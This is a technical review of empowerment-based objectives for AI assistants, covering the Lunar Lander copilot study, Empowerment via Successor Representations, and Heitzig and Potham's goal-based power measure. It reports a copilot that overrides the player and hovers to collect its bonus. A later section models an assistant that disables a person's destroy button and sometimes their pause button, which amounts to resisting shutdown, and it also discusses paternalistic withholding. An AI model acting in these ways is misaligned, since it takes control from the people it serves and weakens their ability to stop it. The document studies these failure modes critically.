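In the second experiment, real people played Lunar Lander, a simple computer game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Beginners usually crash because the craft is fast and hard to steer. Du and colleagues added a copilot, a program that receives the player's commands and can replace them with its own. The copilot's input included the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 commands, but not the location of the flags. It received a reward for landing at the right place, and one version also received the variance bonus, which the program computed from ten random simulations at each step.

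"Assistance via Empowerment" tested weights for the bonus from 0.00001 to 10 and found that 0.001 worked best. With simulated players, the bonus helped most when the player chose a wrong action 30% of the time, raising successful landings from 8.5% to 30.7%. It made almost no difference when the player tended to repeat the previous action: the success rate was 38.4% without the bonus and 37.3% with it.

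Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then played the game. After 25 practice rounds, each played 50 rounds with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. Du and colleagues varied the order so that practice would not favour either copilot. The copilots had already trained for 500 rounds with a simulated player and continued to learn during the study. Participants landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that received the bonus, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.0001).

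This is good evidence that the bonus improved the copilot. Both copilots had the same landing reward and the same record of the player's commands, so these don't explain the difference between them. They do let a copilot partly infer the goal, so the success is not due to empowerment alone, as one referee pointed out. A more important limitation is that the study doesn't report how often participants landed without a copilot, so we can't tell how much either version helped compared with playing alone.

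The evidence that people had more control is weaker. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over the craft at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions. They also gave the copilot with the bonus a higher rating for making parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55), and that difference remained significant after correction. Their comments suggest that this copilot slowed and steadied the craft but took away some of their control over the side thrusters. Most participants were able to adapt to this.

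### Why a copilot might refuse to land

When Du and colleagues raised the weight on the bonus too far, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A hovering craft can still go in many directions, so its simulated final positions vary widely, whereas a craft that has landed stays where it is. A NeurIPS reviewer anticipated that the bonus would give the copilot a reason to stay away from the goal, because more of the simulations end in a landing near it and the variance falls.

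Du and colleagues attribute the hovering to the weight, the setting they varied. They report no experiments with different values of T or γ, so any part the horizon played has to be inferred. Still, there are good reasons to think that either setting could cause the same behaviour.

The return discount γ can determine whether the copilot lands or hovers. Landing earns a single reward and ends the round, while hovering earns a small bonus at every step. If the landing reward is 1 and the weighted bonus is 0.005 per step, hovering forever would be worth 0.005/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 that is 0.5, so the copilot lands. With γ = 0.999 and the same weight it is 5, so the copilot hovers. The real game has a penalty for exceeding a time limit, but this need not reverse the result. With 1,000 steps left and a penalty of 1, hovering is still worth about 2.8 at γ = 0.999. In this simple model, multiplying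 the mean horizon by ten has the same effect on the choice between landing and hovering forever as multiplying the weight by ten.

The look-ahead T also changes the size of the bonus. If each random thrust changes the craft's velocity independently, the variance of its position after T steps grows roughly as T³, so doubling T makes the bonus about eight times larger while the simulated craft stay in the air. A weight of 0.001 that works well with one T could be far too high with a longer one. With a longer T, the simulated craft could also reach the ground from higher up, so the copilot might start avoiding a landing sooner in the descent.

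A shorter horizon might therefore have prevented the hovering at weights where it occurred, but two other problems would remain. One is that the round ends at touchdown, so no choice of T or γ can give the copilot credit for anything the player could do after landing, such as starting another round. In many real tasks, finishing frees a person to do something else, and an objective that stops counting at the finish will score success as a loss of options.

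The other problem is that the bonus measures what the craft could do, not what the player can make it do with the copilot in charge. The simulations apply random thrusts directly to the craft, as if the copilot would never override them. A copilot that ignores every command from the player can therefore hover with a high bonus, even though the player has almost no influence over the craft. Changing the horizon would not correct this, because the simulated thrusts would still bypass the copilot.

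## A random geometric look-ahead: Empowerment via Successor Representations

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Vivek Myers and four colleagues, describes a method called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). ESR estimates a person's influence from recordings of the person and the assistant acting together, whereas Assistance via Empowerment simulates random actions. ESR also replaces the fixed look-ahead of T steps with a geometric one. A successor representation is a learned summary of the states that tend to follow a given situation.

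### How the objective counts later effects

At each step the person takes an action A, the assistant takes its own, and the two together determine the chances of each possible next state. To measure the person's influence, ESR draws a geometric delay K, counted from one, and looks at the state S⁺ that arises K steps later. The influence of the action in state s is

I(A; S⁺ | s) = E[ log P(S⁺ | s, A) / P(S⁺ | s) ]

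The numerator is the probability of the later state given what the person did, and the denominator is its probability given only the present state. Suppose a person puts a pan on the left or the right burner with equal probability, and it is still there at the random later moment with probability 0.8. When the pan is where they put it, the ratio is 0.8/0.5 and its logarithm is 0.68 bits. When it isn't, the ratio is 0.2/0.5 and the logarithm is −1.32 bits. The average, weighted by the probability of each case, is 0.28 bits.

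Between the action and the later state, both the person and the assistant keep acting as they usually do. If the assistant tends to undo the person's choices, the recordings reflect this, so the measured influence is low. A Lunar Lander copilot that ignored every command would therefore receive no reward.

The assistant maximizes the expected discounted sum of these influences, with the same γ as both look-ahead discount and return discount.

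Myers and colleagues also give a geometric picture of the objective. Each action leads to its own probability distribution over later states, and these distributions form the corners of a shape. Influence is the average distance from the average distribution to the corners, weighted by how often the person takes each action. Myers and colleagues equate it with the distance to the farthest corner, which is correct only when the person happens to use their actions in the proportions that maximize influence. For the person who uses the left burner nine times in ten, the distance is 3.3 bits for the right burner and 0.15 bits for the left, so the weighted average is 0.47 bits of influence.

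### Estimating influence from recordings

When the state is an image of a kitchen, nobody can tabulate the probabilities in the formula. ESR instead trains neural networks to recognize which later state belongs with which situation, a technique called contrastive learning:

1. The program picks a batch of moments from the recordings and pairs each with a state from a random number of steps later.
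2. One network converts the state and both actions into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A second does the same for the state and the assistant's action alone, and a third converts the later state.
3. The program scores a situation and a later state by the inner product of their vectors. Training raises the scores of true pairs relative to mismatched pairs from the same batch.

The assistant's reward is the score with the person's action minus the score without it. With perfect training, each score equals the logarithm of how much more likely the later state is after the given situation than in general, plus a constant. The subtraction cancels the general frequency of the later state and leaves the logarithm in the formula for influence, up to a constant, except that both probabilities now also take the assistant's current action into account.

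Training then cycles through three stages. The program records the person and the assistant acting together, updates the networks' scores, and uses a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the assistant to increase the resulting reward. No stage requires guessing the person's goal, but the program must be able to observe the person's actions.

A longer look-ahead probably makes this estimate harder to learn. A state a hundred steps away depends on a hundred of the assistant's actions, and the assistant changes during training, so recordings of its earlier behaviour become a poor guide to distant states sooner than to near ones. Each reward also relies on a single sampled later state, which makes it noisy. Myers and colleagues derived a version that averages over later states, assuming that the states' vectors follow a normal distribution. They suggested that it might suit values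 of γ near 1, but it worked less well in practice.

They also argue that the leftover constant doesn't affect which behaviour is best. This is true if every episode lasts equally long. If the assistant can delay the end of an episode, a positive constant at every step rewards it for doing so, much as the bonus in Lunar Lander rewarded hovering. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, point out that with a limited number of mismatched pairs, the leftover can vary with the situation and the action. If it does, it could make the wrong action look best.

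Song and colleagues adapted the estimator to text to measure the influence of AI agents themselves. In small text-based games, where they could also calculate influence by counting outcomes, the two sets of results had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94. This reasonably supports using the estimator to compare situations, but the individual values are less reliable. In a simulated shop website, entering a valid password scored 0.154 bits on average, while entering an invalid one scored −0.112. The true value can't be negative, so the average error for invalid passwords was at least 0.11 bits, nearly three-quarters of the score for valid ones.

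### Two choices that change places

Changing γ alone can reverse which of two choices an assistant has more reason to protect. Suppose each step lasts a day and a person makes two choices, each between two equally likely options. They put a fruit bowl on the table or the counter. Each day after the first, there is a 10% chance that a housemate puts it in one of those two places at random, possibly where it already was. The person also plants one of two kinds of shrub seed in a window box. The soil looks the same either way until day 50, when the shrub appears and stays for good.

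For the bowl, the chance that the housemate hasn't intervened by the random day K is

r = (1−γ) / (1−0.9γ)

With probability (1+r)/2, the bowl is then where the person put it, and the choice is worth one bit minus the entropy of that probability. The shrub reveals the choice only if K is at least 50, so the seeds are worth γ⁴⁹ bits.

| γ | Mean horizon | Fruit bowl | Shrub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 days | 0.21 bits | 0.006 bits |
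| 0.95 | 20 days | 0.088 bits | 0.081 bits |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 0.006 bits | 0.61 bits |

With γ = 0.9, an assistant that had to disturb one of them would dig up the window box, and with γ = 0.99 it would move the bowl. The ranking changes at about γ = 0.951. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 to make the assistant plan further ahead would therefore also change which of these choices it protects.

The γ at which the ranking reverses depends on what the assistant can observe. If the housemate put the bowl in a cupboard instead of moving it at random, its absence would be visible. The choice would then be worth r bits, or 0.53, 0.34 and 0.09 bits for the three values of γ, and the ranking would reverse at a γ of about 0.97.

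The shrub example also assumes that the assistant cannot tell the two kinds of seed apart. ESR, however, assumes that the person and the assistant share one complete description of the state. If that description included the seeds in the soil, the choice would be worth a full bit for every γ. A household robot sees only part of its surroundings, and Myers and colleagues leave such cases to future work. They also warn that an assistant that can restrict its own observations might exploit the measure instead of helping.

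### What an unknown delay does

The networks receive a later state but not the number of steps before it occurs. For the person who stirs two pots in turn, this cuts the value of the first choice from one bit to about 0.002 bits at γ = 0.9, because the number of steps is almost as likely to be even (47%) as odd (53%).

Choices about timing lose less information. Suppose someone turns the oven on either now or in ten minutes. The oven's state differs between the two choices for the first ten minutes and is the same afterwards. With γ = 0.9 per minute, the state gives 0.65 bits of information about the choice when the look-ahead delay is known. When the delay is unknown, an oven that is on could mean either choice, and the information drops to 0.44 bits.

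In general, the loss from hiding the delay is

average of I(A; S at delay k) − I(A; S⁺) = I(A; K | S⁺)

The average uses the geometric weights, and every quantity is conditional on the present state. The right-hand side is the mutual information between the action and the delay, given the later state. It is zero when the later state reveals the delay, for example because that state includes a clock.

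Hiding the delay also changes how γ affects the objective. Suppose that every day a person makes a choice like the one about the fruit bowl, but about a different object each time. The table gives the discounted total influence of these choices.

| γ | Total with unknown delay | Total with known delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 bits | 3.2 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.61 bits | 4.2 bits |
| 0.999 | 0.07 bits | 4.4 bits |

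When the delay is known, a higher γ increases the total because more of the person's future choices count. But when the delay is unknown, a higher γ reduces the total, because each choice is visible for only a small share of the possible delays, and an observer can't tell whether the present delay is one of them. An assistant trained with γ = 0.999 would therefore have little reason to protect short-lived choices, however many the person makes.

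Hiding the delay can be justified if the aim is to favour stable arrangements. But the person normally knows what time it is and can use a choice whose effects follow a schedule. An assistant that overrides somebody's weekly rota takes away real control, even if the loss is barely detectable at a random moment. Giving all the networks the delay as an extra input would correct this underestimate without changing the geometric weights.

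The two versions are easy to confuse. Song and colleagues expand their definition of influence into a sum over known delays, but neither their networks nor their counting method uses the delay. Both therefore estimate influence at an unknown delay, so their close agreement doesn't show that either matches the expanded formula.

### The gridworld and Overcooked experiments

Myers and colleagues first tested ESR on the gridworld from Assistance via Empowerment, with two, five, seven and ten blocks, averaging the results over 20 training runs. ESR reached about the same reward as that paper's method with two blocks, though it took longer to learn, and did clearly better with more blocks. Goal inference and a method that inferred the person's rewards also failed on all but the easiest version.

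The second test used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The person was again simulated, this time by a program trained to imitate human players, and ESR had to work from images. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | Assistance via Empowerment | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
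| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR scored highest in every kitchen, beating the random assistant by 21% to 40%. That margin is a better guide to how much ESR helped than its much larger lead over Assistance via Empowerment, which did worse than random in every kitchen. The random assistant also beat reward inference by a wide margin in Cramped Room, so some of the comparison methods were weak baselines.

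In Coordination Ring, the trained assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a different pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues interpret this as following the person's lead to increase the impact of their actions. Someone who only wanted to finish a dish soon might have filled the nearly full pot instead.

A horizon too short to reach the finished dish can still produce this behaviour, because the onion is visible in the pot as soon as the person adds it, so the choice counts as influence straight away. If a dish took 30 steps to finish and only the finished dish counted, a look-ahead discount of 0.9 would give it just 4% of the weight. Tests in which the assistant sees the whole kitchen are therefore unlikely to reveal problems with delayed effects.

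Both experiments used simulated people. Real people may have different habits, and they may also adapt to the assistant, which would change a measure based on their habits.

### Only one of the two discounts changed

Myers and colleagues compared their standard assistant (γ = 0.9) with a myopic one (γ = 0) on all four versions of the gridworld. The myopic assistant did far worse. They changed γ only in the reinforcement learning algorithm that adds up the rewards, so the comparison concerns the return discount. The networks that measured influence still learned from states at a range of delays.

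This result is expected when clearing a path takes several moves. A myopic assistant still has a reason not to interfere with the person's present action, because that action's effects on later states count in the assistant's current reward. But it has no reason to start moving a block if doing so will increase only the person's later influence. With γ = 0.9, influence ten steps from now keeps about 35% of its weight, which may be enough to justify moving the block.

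The experiment provides no evidence about how the choice of look-ahead affects results. The written objective implies that the look-ahead discount was also 0.9, but the paper leaves the detailed settings to its published code and reports no test of other values. A direct test would keep the return discount at 0.9 and train the networks with look-ahead discounts of, say, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. The task would need to include delayed effects, because in a fully visible gridworld even a short look-ahead captures most of what a move changes.

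The networks receive the assistant's current action along with the state. Removing the action from their input slowed learning considerably in the harder gridworlds. Myers and colleagues suggest that including it removes noise, since the later state depends on what both the human and the assistant did.

### A guarantee for long horizons

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also offers a theorem that connects influence with what people want. For γ sufficiently close to 1, it states that

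√E ≤ (β/e) · J

where E is the discounted total influence, in units of natural logarithms, and J is the person's expected discounted reward, averaged over the goals they might have and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The number e is about 2.718, and β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions. If the theorem holds, an assistant that increases E also raises the minimum that J can be.

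The result rests on three assumptions:

- **Behaviour:** the person takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the expected discounted reward after that action. They discount with the same γ as the assistant.
- **Coverage:** all patterns of reward across the states are equally likely.
- **Ergodicity:** for some pair of policies, every state has a positive probability of occurring after the starting state.

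Because of the coverage assumption, the theorem doesn't guarantee a better result for any one person. The average over all possible goals can rise while the result for someone with a particular goal gets worse. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and so has fewer options for holidays. An assistant shouldn't discourage that decision to keep the options open.

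The assumption about behaviour also fixes how patient the person is, which a designer might want to leave open. As γ approaches 1, the person in the theorem becomes as patient as the assistant, so the assumption excludes someone who cares mostly about this week. The theorem also doesn't specify how close to 1 γ must be, so we can't rely on it for an assistant trained at γ = 0.9.

The proof has three steps. First, if the person's policy is fixed, the distribution of states eventually settles into a long-run pattern that doesn't depend on the present action. Second, the person's policy depends on their rewards, so an observer can learn about the far future from the action only by learning about those rewards. The action's information about the far future therefore can't exceed its information about the person's rewards. Third, the proof bounds the information about rewards in terms of β and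 J.

### Effects of an action, or evidence about aims

The first two steps of the proof have a consequence that the paper doesn't discuss. For a given person with a given policy, the present action has no effect on the far future. If the action still carries information about the far future, that is because both reflect the person's lasting aims.

Suppose someone in a hallway prefers either the study or the balcony, with equal probability, and goes straight there and stays. An observer who doesn't know the preference can predict from the first step where the person will be later. The measured influence of that step is one bit, whatever γ is. Now suppose a coin toss decides the first step, and the person walks to their preferred room on the next. The first step affects only where they are at a delay of one, and its influence is 0.007 bits at γ = 0.9 and 0.00007 bits at γ = 0.99. Nearly all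 of the original bit was therefore evidence about what the person wanted.

The objective can encourage an assistant to let people with different aims reach different outcomes. If the assistant locked the balcony, people with different preferences would end up in the same place, and their measured influence would fall. But as γ approaches 1 in a world where effects fade, the objective gives little protection to choices that don't reflect a lasting aim, such as a whim or an experiment.

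How often the assistant gets credit for the same aim depends on what the state records. If the person passes through the hallway every morning and the state contains no history, each trip counts as a new bit of influence, even though the person's preference hasn't changed. The version of the objective in the proof takes the whole history into account, so the assistant gets no further credit for an aim that earlier actions have already revealed.

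The limit has another problem, because the theorem scales the reward at each step by 1−γ to keep the total between 0 and 1, so a higher γ makes each step matter less. Suppose a person can switch between two rooms every minute, and the better room gives a reward of 1−γ per minute while the other gives none. Choosing the better room for the next minute adds γ(1−γ) to the total reward. With β = 5, the person chooses it 61% of the time at γ = 0.9, 51% at γ = 0.99 and 50.1% at γ = 0.999. In a world without lasting effects, someone with a fixed β therefore acts almost at random as γ approaches 1, and an observer can learn almost nothing about their aims from their actions.

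Raising β along with γ would keep the person's behaviour purposeful but weaken the guarantee. For the person to choose the better room 95% of the time at γ = 0.99, β must be about 300. A total influence of one bit would then guarantee a reward of only about 0.008 on the scale from 0 to 1.

Song and colleagues restate the theorem for AI agents with much the same proof, but their J includes a bonus for varied actions. If the agent keeps varying its actions, this bonus grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so nearly any such agent would then satisfy the inequality, whether or not it achieved its goals.

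### Permanent effects

The first step of the proof works only if the effects of every action eventually fade. The ergodicity assumption doesn't ensure this, because it requires only that every state can be reached from the starting state under some pair of policies. It still allows actions that nobody can undo.

For example, suppose a person at a fork can wait, go left or go right, and both paths are one-way. Every state can follow the starting state, so the world meets the assumption. Let β be 0.1, which makes the person choose almost at random. As γ approaches 1, the total influence of their choices at the fork approaches about one bit (0.69 nats), because the path they take permanently affects where they end up. The left side of the theorem's inequality is then about 0.83. The right side can't exceed 0.1/e, or about 0.04, because J is at most 1. The inequality fails, so the theorem needs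 a stronger assumption than the one it states.

A natural repair is to require that, under the policies in use, every state can eventually lead to every other. The far future would then not depend on the present action, as the proof requires. Myers and colleagues mention a special case, a world that regularly resets to a random state drawn from all possible ones, which erases the effects of earlier actions. But the stronger assumption rules out permanent effects. In a real kitchen, a person can't uncrack the last egg or get back a family recipe that the assistant has thrown away, and decisions like these are a large part of the case for a long look-ahead.

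## Separate discounts for the human's goals and the assistant's concern

*Empowerment via Successor Representations* uses one discount factor for two purposes. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose an objective with a separate factor for each. The factor γ_h reduces the value of goals the person can reach only later, while γ_r, a return discount, reduces the weight of the person's power at later moments. An earlier version of the objective appeared in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025).

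Both versions measure power by goals instead of information. A goal is a set of states the person might want to bring about, such as all the states with soup on the table. The assistant needs a list of possible goals, a model of how the world responds to actions, and a model of what the person would do given each goal. It doesn't try to work out which goal the person has.

### From goals to bits of power

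For each goal, the assistant calculates a discounted chance of attainment, C. If the goal is already attained, C is 1. If the world has ended without it, C is 0. In every other state

C = γ_h · E[C at the next step]

The expectation covers the behaviour of a person with that goal, other people and the assistant itself. If the assistant is about to lock a door, it therefore gets no credit for the goals behind that door.

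The person's power in bits is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent ζ is above 1, which favours reliable options. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham recommend, two goals that the person can attain for certain give one bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give none.

Suppose a person can leave the kitchen as it is, make tea in 5 minutes, make soup in 30 or bake bread in 180, and always succeeds. The table shows how much each goal adds to the sum when ζ = 2.

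| γ_h per minute | As it is | Tea | Soup | Bread | Effective number of goals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 1.35 | 0.43 bits |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 2.48 | 1.31 bits |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 3.63 | 1.86 bits |

An assistant with γ_h = 0.9 would have almost no reason to keep the oven free for bread. The exponent also shortens the horizon, because squaring C replaces γ_h with its square. With γ_h = 0.99, the contributions fall by about 2% per minute, so the mean horizon is about 50 minutes instead of 100.

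Under a geometric look-ahead, raising the discount factor shifts protection from choices with brief effects to choices with lasting ones. Raising γ_h doesn't cause this shift, because the calculation stops as soon as the person attains the goal. If behaviour stays the same, a higher γ_h can only increase a goal's contribution. The disadvantage is that having soup for a minute counts as much as having it all evening, unless the designer lists goals that specify how long something should last.

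### The discount on goals is a pragmatic choice

Heitzig and Potham start from six axioms about C. One says that a goal must be worth less than 1 until the person attains it, because goals can become irrelevant over time. Another says that the value of an unattained goal depends only on the probabilities of its possible values at the next step. Together, the six axioms imply that

C = F(E[f(C at the next step)])

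for some increasing functions F and f. Heitzig and Potham then choose the simplest option, f(x) = x and F(x) = γ_h·x, and say openly that this is a pragmatic choice.

The same axioms would allow F(x) = x/(1 + kx). A goal that the person is certain to attain in n steps would then be worth 1/(1 + kn), the hyperbolic discount. With k = 0.01, bread in 180 minutes would be worth 0.36, compared with 0.16 for γ_h = 0.99. So the axioms require later goals to count for less, but they don't require a geometric discount or set its rate.

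If γ_h stands for the risk that a goal lapses, a designer could choose it by estimating how long people keep their goals. But a wish for tea probably lapses sooner than a wish to learn the piano, and a single γ_h discounts both at the same rate.

### Adding up power over people and time

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, point out that earlier work on empowerment-based assistance assumed an assistant helping one person in isolation. Heitzig and Potham combine the power of everyone affected:

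P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Each person adds a penalty of 2^(−ξI), which shrinks as their power I grows. With ξ = 1, two people with one bit of power each add ½, for a total of 1. If the assistant took away one person's only bit, that person's penalty alone would be 1, so no gain for the other could make up for the loss.

The penalties then add up over time. Along one possible future, the total is

2^(−ηP₀) + γ_r·2^(−ηP₁) + γ_r²·2^(−ηP₂) + …

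and the assistant favours actions with a low expected total. It does so "softly", meaning that it usually picks the better action but sometimes picks another, in case its measure of power is wrong. The table lists the axioms that lead to this formula.

| Axiom | Requirement | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | A moment at which two futures have equal power doesn't affect which future ranks higher | The total is a sum over moments |
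| Prefix independence | Adding the same first moment to two futures doesn't change their order | Each further step multiplies the weight by the same factor, γ_r |
| Impatience | Of two neighbouring moments, it is better if the one with more power comes first | γ_r is below 1 |
| Delay invariance | Lowering power by the same number of bits at every moment doesn't change the order of two futures | Each moment contributes its bits, or an exponential function of them |
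| Disempowerment focus | Adding a final moment of unlimited power changes nothing | See below |
| Additivity | In one-step worlds with one person, the power in two unrelated parts adds up | The result is a logarithm of the sum |

Heitzig and Potham conclude that three forms remain: a plain discounted sum of bits, one that favours uneven power over time and one that penalizes it. They choose the third. But the disempowerment-focus axiom already rules out the first two, because a final moment of unlimited power would make both totals infinite.

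The impatience axiom is harder to justify. Their world is finite, so the total would be finite even without a discount, and only this axiom excludes γ_r = 1. They describe most of these axioms as standard and give no separate argument for this one. The ethical objection to pure time preference therefore applies here too, and the axioms don't determine how far below 1 γ_r should be.

The parameter η sets how strongly the objective penalizes uneven power. In the earlier example, a person at a cluttered worktop has one bit a minute, which here means one bit of goal-based power. Clearing the worktop would leave them with none for ten minutes and two bits a minute afterwards. An assistant that adds up bits clears the worktop if its return discount is above 0.933. With ξ = 1, the threshold rises to 0.960 for η = 1, 0.978 for η = 2 and 0.994 for η = 4. A larger η makes the assistant less willing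 to impose a temporary loss for a lasting gain, much as a lower γ_r would. A designer who wants the assistant to make such trade-offs has to set η and γ_r together.

Heitzig and Potham add up over people first and then over time. They also describe the reverse order, in which each person has a separate discount that could reflect their life expectancy. The order can matter when one person bears most of the losses. Suppose that at every moment one of two people is powerless and the other has one bit of power. Adding up over people first gives the same total whether they take turns being powerless or one of them is always powerless. If both have the same discount and ξ is above 1, adding up over time first penalizes the case where one person is always powerless more than the case where they take turns.

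The other choice is the parameter ρ, which sets how much the objective penalizes risk in uncertain futures. Only ρ = 1 gives a Bellman equation for the total penalty. With any other value, an assistant may change its plan as time passes despite its geometric discount, because penalties from earlier moments affect how it weighs later risks. The calculations below use ρ = 1.

### Whether distant losses keep their weight

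Delay invariance means that the assistant's choice between two actions stays the same if an obstacle delays every goal by the same number of steps at every moment. The delay shrinks every C by the same factor, so everyone's power falls by the same number of bits and every penalty grows by the same factor. This is an idealization, because another axiom requires that the person always has some goal already attained, and such a goal can't be delayed.

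Heitzig and Potham make a further claim, that delays subtract the same amount from the value of every action and so leave the differences unchanged. They conclude that the assistant has a reason to avoid disempowering people even in the far future. But their own Bellman equation doesn't support this when the loss of power itself lies further away. Writing D for the expected total penalty, the equation is

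D(s) = 2^(−ηP(s)) + γ_r · E[D(s′)]

If two actions have different effects only after n steps, both totals include the same penalties for the first n steps, and γ_rⁿ multiplies the part that differs. The ratio between the totals therefore approaches 1 as n grows.

For example, suppose one action keeps a person's power at three bits, while another permanently reduces it to zero after n steps. Let γ_r = 0.99 and ξ = η = 1, and let the assistant choose actions with the same randomness as in the 2025 experiment, where the odds between two actions equal the ratio of their penalties raised to the fifth power.

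| Steps until the loss | Odds in favour of the harmless action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32,768 to 1 |
| 100 | about 570 to 1 |
| 500 | 1.25 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.002 to 1 |

If the claim held, the odds would be 32,768 to 1 in every row. This would require a waiting period with no penalty, which is possible only if the person had unlimited power during it. In general, how far ahead the assistant protects people still depends on γ_r.

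### Asking for confirmation

The clearest use of γ_h is in an example where an assistant decides how many times to confirm an order. A person wants one of two tasks done, but presses the wrong button with probability ε at each step. The assistant commits in advance to act only after k matching presses (one order and k−1 confirmations). If the presses don't match, the person starts again.

All k presses are right with probability p = (1−ε)^k and all are wrong with probability ε^k, so the person has to start again with probability q = 1 − p − ε^k. Each round takes k steps. Adding up the chances of success in the first round, the second and so on gives

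C = γ_h^k · p / (1 − γ_h^k · q)

With a 10% error rate and one confirmation, p is 0.81 and q is 0.18. If γ_h = 0.99, then C = 0.9801 × 0.81 / (1 − 0.9801 × 0.18) = 0.964. The assistant picks the k with the largest C.

| Confirmations | γ_h = 0.9 | γ_h = 0.99 | γ_h = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.810** | 0.891 | 0.899 |
| 1 | 0.768 | **0.964** | 0.985 |
| 2 | 0.662 | 0.958 | **0.995** |
| 3 | 0.556 | 0.941 | 0.994 |

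The assistant therefore obeys the first order at γ_h = 0.9, asks for one confirmation at 0.99 and asks for two at 0.999. One confirmation raises the chance that it does the right task from 90% to 98.8%, but takes 2.4 steps on average instead of one. Two confirmations raise the chance to 99.9% and take 4.1 steps on average. For γ_h near 1, Heitzig and Potham give the approximation k ≈ ln(1−γ_h)/ln ε. At a 10% error rate, each tenfold increase in the mean horizon adds one confirmation. Their 2025 version did not discount the successful round, so it reported two confirmations at γ_h = 0.99.

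The length of a step matters here too. If γ_h is 0.9 per minute but a button press takes five seconds, the factor per press is about 0.991, and the assistant asks once instead of obeying immediately. The number of confirmations doesn't always rise with the human's error rate. With γ_h = 0.99, the assistant asks for no confirmation at a 1% error rate, one at 10% and two at 30%, but only one at 48%, because someone so unreliable often fails to confirm a correct order.

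The calculation assumes γ_r = 0, so the assistant counts only the person's power when it offers the procedure. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham expected a higher γ_r to lead to more confirmations, because waiting keeps the person's choice open. Whether it does depends on what happens after the task. In their example the game ends there, so each extra step adds another penalty. With ζ = 2, ξ = η = 1 and both discounts at 0.99, the expected total penalty is 1.6 for obeying at once and 2.3 for asking once, so the assistant obeys. If the person remained without a choice forever after the task, the totals would be 99.6 and 98.9, and the assistant would ask.

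Heitzig and Potham contrast this with assistants that maximize channel capacity, the information measure behind empowerment. They say that such an assistant would have no reason to ask, and that one using the discounted version from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* would obey immediately. A mistaken order determines the outcome as fully as an intended one, so obeying it immediately gives it a full bit of influence.

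They don't calculate the influence when the assistant asks for confirmation. At a look-ahead discount of 0.9, one confirmation reduces the first order's influence to 0.61 bits if the two tasks are equally likely, the result is permanent, and the state records the pending order. With a return discount of zero, as in their example, the assistant would indeed obey at once. With a return discount of 0.9, it would also count the influence of the confirming press, bringing the total to 1.06 bits, and would slightly prefer to ask, even though its objective doesn't account for mistakes.

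### Being paused and being destroyed

Heitzig and Potham also ask whether an assistant would let a person pause or destroy it. In their model, the assistant can enable or disable a button for each. The assistant can resume helping after a pause, but not after being destroyed. The person has more power when the assistant is active, and each working button adds a little more because it gives them another thing to control.

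Suppose the person has 100 effective goals with the assistant's help and 90 without it, and each enabled button adds one. With ξ = η = 1, their equations give the following limits. The last column assumes a 5% chance of being paused at each step.

| γ_r | Pause button stays enabled if the chance of being paused is below | Destroy button also stays enabled if the chance of being destroyed is below |
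|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.1% per step | 0.94% per step |
| 0.99 | 9.2% per step | 0.086% per step |
| 0.999 | 9.1% per step | 0.0085% per step |

The limit for pausing hardly changes with γ_r, because the person loses ten goals only while the pause lasts. After destruction, they lose ten goals at every later moment, so a tenfold increase in the mean horizon makes the limit for destruction about ten times stricter. With γ_r = 0, the assistant would leave both buttons enabled whatever the probabilities. In most of the settings considered, the assistant allows pausing and prevents destruction.

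The result on pausing depends on how much power a button adds. The paper's text gives the person's power in bits, but the proof uses the same figures as numbers of goals. Under the paper's additivity axiom, an unrelated button that the person can freely set to either position should add one bit, which would double the number of goals to 200 while the assistant is active and 180 while it is paused. Both exceed the 100 available without the button, so the assistant would always leave the pause button enabled.

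A more fundamental problem is that the assistant uses its own model to judge how useful it is. If the model is wrong and the assistant overestimates its help, it may disable a button that the person needs because of that error. The measure also gives no special weight to control over the assistant, since being able to destroy it counts as one goal among a hundred.

A long return horizon can also make the assistant paternalistic. Heitzig and Potham (2025) consider a pill that would put a person in a permanent coma. For someone with 100 effective goals and γ_r = 0.99, the assistant would provide the pill only if the chance that they would take it was below about one in a million per step. With γ_r = 0.9, the limit would be about eleven in a million. Few people would object to caution about this pill, but the same reasoning applies to any choice that permanently reduces a person's options, including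 choices they have good reason to make.

### What the objective takes as given

All these results come from models with only a few states, in which the assistant knows how the world works and how people behave. A wrong model of people's behaviour can change the results. In the confirmation example, if a person makes mistakes 1% of the time but the assistant assumes 30%, the assistant asks for two confirmations at γ_h = 0.99 when the correct number is zero.

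The list of goals can also affect the horizon. If a designer lists twenty kinds of tea and one kind of bread, the quick tea goals dominate the person's measured power even when γ_h is close to 1. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that describing some goals in more detail than others can distort the measure. They suggest making every possible state a goal, but the designer must still decide how finely to divide the states.

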